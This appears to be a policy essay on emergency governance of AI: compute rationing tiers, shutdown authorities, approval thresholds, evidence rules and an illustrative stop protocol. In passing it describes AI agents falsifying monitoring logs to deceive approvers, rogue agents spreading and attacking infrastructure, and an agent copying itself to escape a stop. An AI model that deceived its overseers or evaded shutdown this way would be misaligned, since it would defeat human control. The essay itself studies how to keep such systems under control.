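Compute has an advantage over oil here, because a cloud operator can see minute by minute how much a customer is using. The operator could set aside 30 units for the hospitals and lend out whatever they were not using. If they really needed only 15, business continuity would get its full 35 units back. The hospitals could reclaim their share within minutes, provided the borrowers' work could be paused.

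A hospital might use the same account to run an intensive-care alarm and a program that writes fundraising letters, so the amount of computing it uses does not show what the computing is for. Priority tiers should therefore apply to individual tasks, just as American telephone carriers give restoration priority to particular circuits. A hospital could have one digital key for its alarm and another for everything else. Auditors could later check a sample of the programs that used the priority key, without having to read patients' records during the emergency.

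An authority could also check requests against past use, but past use can understate need in an emergency. A hospital treating flood victims may need twice its normal capacity. If the authority allowed only 15 units because the tier had used 15 the month before, the hospitals that the flood hit hardest would not get enough. It would be better to grant the extra capacity at once and ask for evidence within a few days. A customer that could not justify the extra units would pay for them and might lose its automatic right to extra capacity next time.

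Advance enrolment gives officials time to make these checks, whereas during an outage they would have to take a hospital's claim on trust. Enrolment should also record the hospital's suppliers so that the authority does not cut them off by mistake, as Texas utilities did when they cut power to gas plants. The telephone scheme can miss small clinics. To avoid this, cloud operators could enrol the obvious cases automatically and keep a few units free for late requests.

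### Who pays for the interruption

In the honest version of the example, consumers and developers give up 40 units so that others can keep 60. They have a fair claim to something in return, and the terms are easier to agree before an emergency.

Suppose all users normally pay $1 a unit. The operator offers a 10% discount to customers who agree to lose service in an emergency, and the consumer and training tiers accept. The discount on their 40 units costs $4. Spreading that over the 60 protected units adds about 7 cents to the price of each, a modest insurance premium. Customers who lose service have then agreed to it in advance, and developers who cannot tolerate a delay can pay to avoid one.

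The premium is too small to stop exaggeration by itself, so the checks on use would still be necessary. The life-critical users would pay about $1 more to enrol 30 units instead of 15, and most hospitals would probably think that worth paying. A higher premium would deter them, but would deter the poorest clinics first.

An operator that cuts off a retailer to serve a hospital has probably broken its contract with the retailer, so it would need the kind of immunity that Australia gives companies under its step-in power. The Defense Production Act and both versions of the EU Chips Act also release a company from liability when it breaks a contract to obey a priority order.

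### The case for letting prices decide

An authority could instead let the price of compute rise until demand fell to 60 units. A studio making advertisements might postpone its work, while a drug company in the middle of an urgent trial paid more and carried on. No official would have to rank the two users or know about them. Priority tiers are cruder. The tiers in the example put every consumer below every business, although a blind person who uses an AI program to read letters may need it more than a firm needs its sales forecast.

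Prices also discourage users from exaggerating their needs, since a company that needs 15 units has little reason to buy 30 at triple the usual price. High prices increase supply because companies with idle processors can profit by renting them out. Operators that expect to earn more in a shortage also have a reason to keep spare capacity beforehand, and a price cap would remove that incentive.

The oil shock of 2026 supports this argument. World oil demand was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, a drop more than three times the average flow from emergency stocks. According to Al Bayan's account of the IEA's report, high prices caused part of this drop. Some of it came from people who could not get fuel, but high prices brought about much of the reduction that officials might otherwise have sought through rationing.

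However, high prices allocate capacity by ability to pay, which is a poor guide to who is in danger. A trading firm might outbid an ambulance service with a fixed annual budget. The government could give the ambulance service money to bid with, but it would first have to identify the service as essential, so it would still need a list of protected users.

The other difficulty is speed, because higher prices can bring out new supply only if somebody is able to provide it in time. During the Texas emergency of February 2021, regulators held the wholesale price of electricity at its ceiling of $9,000 a megawatt-hour for about four days, but frozen power stations could not respond, and some customers received enormous bills. In an hour-long outage, few organisations would have time to approve a higher price. The few large cloud operators might also profit from a shortage they could have relieved.

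A subsidy can protect people from high prices and still give them a reason to use less. In 2023 Germany subsidised the price of gas for 80% of each household's expected consumption, and households paid the full contract price for the rest. They could afford to stay warm, but they still saved the full price of each unit they didn't use, so they had good reason to turn down the heating.

In the example, this would mean reserving 25 units for life-critical services, government and cyber-defence at the normal price, and auctioning the other 35 among users who normally take 75. Hospitals would pay the auction price for anything above their recorded need, and get a refund if they later proved that the emergency had increased that need. They could sell unused units. Officials would have to decide only who gets the 25 reserved units, and would no longer need to decide whether payroll matters more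 than food deliveries.

The auction makes most sense in a shortage that lasts weeks or longer, when companies have time to adjust their budgets and move their work. Fixed tiers are safer in the first hours of an outage because operators can apply them immediately. An authority could start with the tiers and switch to the auction after, say, three days. If it announced the switch date in advance, businesses could prepare their bids.

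## How centralised should the authority be, and what rules should bind it?

The right degree of centralisation depends on the emergency. Sharing out scarce compute requires a body that can see across several providers, but the fastest way to stop a dangerous agent is usually through the one company that controls its account or server. Existing proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to companies.

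### Four designs

The least centralised design makes companies responsible for stopping their own systems and lets a public authority step in when they fail. Under Perez's detailed proposal for such a design, every company that controls a point where an agent can be stopped would have to keep a working means of stopping it there. Because no company controls all the points, the companies would also have to adopt a joint interruption plan before deployment. If serious harm were imminent, a public agency could order cloud operators, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools to halt a specified activity. The agency would have to give reasons for each order and state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

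Perez expects some stops to fail and proposes measures to limit the damage. The law could require a delay before some of an agent's instructions, such as large bank transfers, take irreversible effect. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly separates response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand).

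The research organisation RAND would also give developers much of the early work. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. The report finds that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so a developer that wanted to keep earning from a model could argue that one was not yet needed.

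The response to Conficker, a self-spreading malicious program that appeared in November 2008, is a discouraging precedent for cooperation that no authority can enforce. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the program. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

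H.R. 9917 and the British amendment both move towards a more centralised design, in which one national authority makes the decisions. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a government can have wide powers over companies without having one office ready to use them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel must include") that several Chinese ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and that China has no specialised central body for AI safety.

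An authority without its own testers would depend on the company it might have to stop. The United States has a specialised testing centre in the Commerce Department, but Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year and let the centre advise senior officials directly. CNAS (2025) lists incident response among three capacities the federal government needs, and says the White House's AI Action Plan leaves questions about legal authority open. Perez thinks a single authority over every point of interruption would also have the difficult job of keeping in contact with each company, putting their actions in the right order and checking that every stop had worked. He thinks dividing the power among several agencies would make this even harder.

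An independent coordinator would resemble the Texas grid operator, ERCOT. Companies would share measurements with it, and it would give orders under published thresholds, but companies would choose how to comply. Other proposals include parts of this design. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and the organisations cannot compel access to a model. Perez wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and contest developers' findings. Neither proposal would let evaluators order a stop.

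The most centralised design is an international "Off Switch", Barnett and Scher's term for the capacity to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They separate building this capacity from deciding to use it, so governments that disagree about the danger could still build it together. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under this approach, and the risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. They rate that last risk as high under a US government project to dominate AI. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour the Off Switch.

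According to Barnett and colleagues, officials could already track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres without new technology, but moving AI compute into a small number of registered data centres would take significantly more work. This would make a shutdown easier because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch and close, but it would make shortages worse because a fire at one site would cut off a larger share of AI services. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI.

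| | Companies with a public backstop | National authority | Independent coordinator | International control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes if the company notices and agrees | Hours, as in June 2026 | Minutes if a published threshold applies | Slow unless governments agree on triggers in advance |
| Information | Good about a company's own systems, poor about others | Depends on reports and skilled staff | Good if members must share data | Depends on inspection and on what governments disclose |
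| Resistance to attack | No single target, but uneven defences | One valuable target | One valuable target, though companies can check its orders | Several governments could hold separate keys, but each adds people to deceive |
| Openness to abuse | Companies may delay costly stops | Politicians may target critics or rivals | Large members may gain too much influence | Powerful states may use it against competitors |
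| Reach abroad | Wherever the company controls servers | Domestic companies, including many of their foreign servers | Member companies | Widest, if the main AI powers join |

No design is best on every row, but an authority can use different designs for different tasks. Companies are best placed to make the first, narrow stop, because they can see their own systems and act on them. A national authority is necessary when a company refuses or when several have to act together. A coordinator is better suited to compute shortages, which providers can measure, than to disputes about whether a model is dangerous. Countries are much closer to exchanging warnings than to sharing control.

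### The US–China incident channel

By mid-November 2026, the United States and China were still setting up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in September to create one, though their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in a New York speech on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the official text quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The plan does not let either government stop a system in the other country.

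A warning could still keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for a state attack, for example if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without anyone in Washington intending it. But shortly before the two presidents were due to discuss the channel on 18 and 19 November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported doubts about what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

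A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so officials may have nothing to pass on. Even with a perfect hotline, US officials could not have told Beijing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI found that they were its own.

### How many people should have to agree?

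A rule that makes stopping easier reduces missed stops but increases wrongful ones. One way to manage the trade is to have *n* people judge the evidence and stop the system if at least *k* of them approve. If each approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a stop is

P(stop) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Take three approvers who each approve a justified stop with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.05. If any two can order a stop, the probability that they order a justified one is

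3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972.

They miss the other 2.8%. The same calculation with 0.05 gives the probability of a wrongful stop.

| Approvals needed | Justified stops missed | Unjustified stops ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The percentages don't show how common false alarms may be. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 alarms justify a stop. If any one of the three approvers can order a stop, they miss almost none of the 50 but stop about 135 harmless systems. If two must agree, they miss one or two dangerous systems and stop about seven harmless ones. If all three must agree, they miss 13 or 14 dangerous systems and almost never stop a harmless one.

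With these figures, accepting one approval instead of two is worthwhile only if a missed stop does more than about 95 times as much harm as a wrongful one. That may well be true of pausing one account for an hour. Requiring all three approvals is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a missed one, which could be true of stopping a model that many hospitals use. An authority could therefore let one person order a brief pause and require more approvals for broader measures.

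### When approvers share the same evidence

These results assume that the approvers make mistakes independently. If all three read the same monitoring log and an AI agent has falsified it, as in the hacking example from Colgan and colleagues, they may all make the same mistake.

In this scenario, each approver's overall accuracy stays the same, but the shared evidence misleads all three in 8% of justified cases and 4% of unjustified ones. They judge independently in the remaining cases.

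| Approvals needed | Justified stops missed | Unjustified stops ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Any two | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| All three | 13.9% | 4.0% |

When two approvals are required, the approvers now miss almost three times as many justified stops as before and order more than five times as many wrongful ones. Requiring unanimity adds no useful protection against wrongful stops, because the same bad evidence persuades every approver. If the approvers always made the same judgement, they would miss 10% of justified stops and order 5% of unjustified ones under each rule, as a single approver would.

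Separate judges can agree and still share an error, as Perez found in his own study of AI incidents. He rechecked 24 cases on which his two AI coders had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had chosen difficult cases, so that rate does not apply to the whole study.

A better panel would therefore give each approver different evidence. One could examine the developer's records, another the records of the victim and the hosting firm, and a third could have testers probe the model. Each should record a decision before seeing the others'. The decisions would still not be fully independent, since a very capable agent might deceive all three approvers, but it would have to falsify more than one set of records to do so.

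### How strong must the evidence be?

The approvers also need a rule for what to approve. A simple one is to stop a system if

probability of danger × harm averted > cost of stopping.

The lowest probability of danger that justifies a stop is the harm the stop would cause divided by the harm it would avert if the danger is real. For example, investigators might suspect a flaw in a model that many companies use for their purchasing agents. They could suspend the one customer whose agent has behaved strangely, or withdraw the model from everyone.

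| Measure | Cost of stopping | Harm averted if the flaw is real | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one customer for a day | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Withdraw the model for 30 days | $300 million | $500 million | 60% |

If investigators think there is a 5% chance that the flaw is real, they should suspend the customer but leave the model running for others. The suspension also gives them a day to investigate. If they then raise their estimate to 70%, withdrawing the model becomes worthwhile.

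Even a narrow measure can cost more than the harm it prevents. If the agent had copies elsewhere and suspending the customer would avert only $10,000 of harm, the suspension would not be worth its $20,000 cost, even if the danger were certain. Doubling the length of an outage can also more than double its cost, which is another reason to begin with short orders and make officials decide again whether to continue them.

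The rule has a serious weakness when officials fear a catastrophe. If they put the possible harm at $1 trillion, a 0.03% probability would justify the $300 million withdrawal. Nobody can reliably estimate probabilities that small, so a minister could defend almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster. The law should also require specific evidence, such as a repeatable test or records of an actual intrusion.

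### What emergency exercises found

RAND has tested how American decision-makers might respond to an emergency far more severe than any so far. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times, starting in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

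In the scenario, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they thought it would be an act of war and wanted to deter further aggression, for example around Taiwan. If AI agents had acted on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They considered the two responses incompatible. An incident channel would be most useful in this situation, provided each side believed what the other said.

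In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems, manual backups for essential services, and a response plan written before the crisis. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They were also unsure what harm their emergency measures would do. Some steps seemed sensible whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

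The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would want to know in such a crisis. It provides little evidence of how likely the crisis is, because RAND wrote the rogue agents into the scenario. It also didn't test whether a shutdown would work, since nobody had to switch anything off.

The electricity industry practises on a much larger scale. Since 2011, North American utilities and officials have simulated attacks on the grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx. AI companies and their critical customers could combine similar joint exercises with live tests on a few machines. Discussion during the exercises could reveal that two people each expect the other to make a decision, and the live tests could find faults that discussion would miss, such as an expired password.

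### An illustrative protocol

An emergency protocol could combine the approval rule and the evidence rule in a graduated response. The five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could serve as a model for its alert levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products people already use, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale is useful for tracking whether loss of control is becoming more common, but an emergency authority also needs to know how urgent a single case is and what it may do about it.

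The time limits and evidence requirements in the following version are illustrative.

| Level | Evidence required | Who may decide | Strictest measure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One unexplained warning sign, such as an agent using a credential nobody gave it | The company that sees it | Suspend one program or account | 1 hour if automatic, 24 hours if staff decide |
| Alert | Warning signs from two separate sources, or a repeatable test that reveals a serious flaw | The authority's duty officer, acting alone | Restrict one customer or one capability | 24 hours |
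| Emergency | Serious harm has begun or is imminent, and narrower measures have failed or would be too slow | Two of three approvers | Stop a model or the machines running it | 72 hours |
| Extension | New evidence that the danger continues | A judge, at the authority's request | Continue the existing measure | 14 days, renewable only with further evidence |

These limits apply to what a company must do, so a developer could still choose to withdraw its own model for longer. In a compute shortage, the authority would use measured capacity and priority tiers instead.

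At the alert level, the authority would tell hospitals and other critical users to prepare their fallbacks and ask cloud operators to keep capacity free for them. Before stopping a whole model, it would normally give 30 minutes' notice, but it could shorten this if it expected the wait to cause more harm than an abrupt stop. It should send the warning through a channel the agent can't read and shouldn't say which system is the target, because the agent might otherwise use the time to copy itself.

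**Records.** Every order would require all the companies involved to preserve their records and copy them to storage that the agent cannot change.

The company and the users who lost service could appeal the order at once, but it would stay in force during the appeal. Someone outside the authority would review the evidence within 48 hours. The authority would publish its reasons within a week, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

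The shutdown order would set a test that the model must pass before returning to service. For example, outside testers might recreate the conditions of the original failure 1,000 times. If the failure never recurred, they could be about 95% confident that its rate under those conditions was below 0.3%. Even then, the model would first return with limited permissions. If the authority and the company disagreed about the result, a judge would decide within days.

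**Exercises.** Twice a year, the authority would call companies without warning and measure how long they took to find the right account and suspend it. Once a year, each large provider would stop a model at one data centre, and a few hospitals would switch to their fallbacks for an hour.

Amazon's discovery about Fable 5 in June could have reached the alert level, because testers could reproduce it. The duty officer could have restricted security-related requests to the model for 24 hours while testers checked whether other models gave the same answers. On the public evidence, two approvers would have had little reason to withdraw the whole model. This assumes Anthropic had already built a way to restrict those requests, which the protocol would have to require.

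The Hugging Face attack would have met the test for the emergency level, but the authority would not have known whom to order to stop. It could have sent details of the attack to all large developers and cloud operators and required them to search their own records.

### Would a central switch invite attack?

A criminal who could forge a stop order might cut off thousands of businesses, and the Triton malware shows that attackers target safety systems. Perez warns that giving more people the power to order a stop also creates more identities to steal. He wants every recipient to verify who sent a command and whether that person has the authority to require that measure.

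A central authority can stop AI models without a central switch by sending signed orders to companies, which verify them and use their own controls. If an emergency order needs two of three digital keys, a thief with one key cannot stop a model, and the authority can still act if it loses one. If the order needed all three, an attacker could block every stop by disabling one key. The keys must not depend on the same login system, or one break-in could compromise all of them.

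This arrangement reduces the danger of attack but delays a stop, because companies have to check the order first. The delay matters less if companies can already suspend suspicious accounts on their own authority. The effects of a forged order should also be limited, so a key that can suspend one customer for a day should not be able to shut down every data centre.

### Would governments misuse it?

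The risk of political misuse is harder to reduce by technical means, because a minister who abuses the power may hold a genuine key. Other governments have cited security when shutting down the internet during protests, and an American president might similarly call a chatbot that criticises the government a threat to national security.

Supporters of an emergency law can reply that governments already improvise, as the US government did with its June export order. A law with published grounds and quick review would be better if it replaced this improvisation. But it might just add another power, so it should state that officials may not use export controls or other general laws to stop an AI service used within the country. Congress could make exceptions, but it would have to debate them openly.

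The protocol would also forbid stopping a model for its political opinions and put judges in charge of long stops. These safeguards work only where judges are independent and officials obey them. In a country where neither is true, a strong central authority would probably make abuse easier, and leaving most stops to companies would be safer, even though a necessary stop would be more likely to be missed.

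In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about what the measures could achieve. The specialists answered in January and February 2025, before the emergencies of 2026 provided practical cases to consider.

### Would companies report less?

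A company that fears a shutdown may decide not to look for problems, or may describe the ones it finds vaguely. The authority would then lose information it needs to act early. This loss is easy to overlook because there is no record of what went unreported.

In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI authority could likewise promise not to fine companies for problems they report promptly and honestly. California already exempts incident reports under SB 53 from public-records requests.

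Immunity from fines would not compensate a developer for losing customers during a stop. A graduated response would make that loss less likely for developers who report early, because the authority would usually impose only a narrow restriction. A concealed problem might grow until the authority had to withdraw the whole model. Developers would have more reason to report if they believed the authority would try narrow restrictions first.

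The authority should also have other sources of information. Perez notes that California and Connecticut forbid the largest developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Banks and hospitals can supply evidence from their own use of a model, but under the EU AI Act they must notify the provider of a serious incident before the regulator. Perez would have them notify both at once. A developer that knew its customers and employees could report a problem would gain less by keeping quiet about it.
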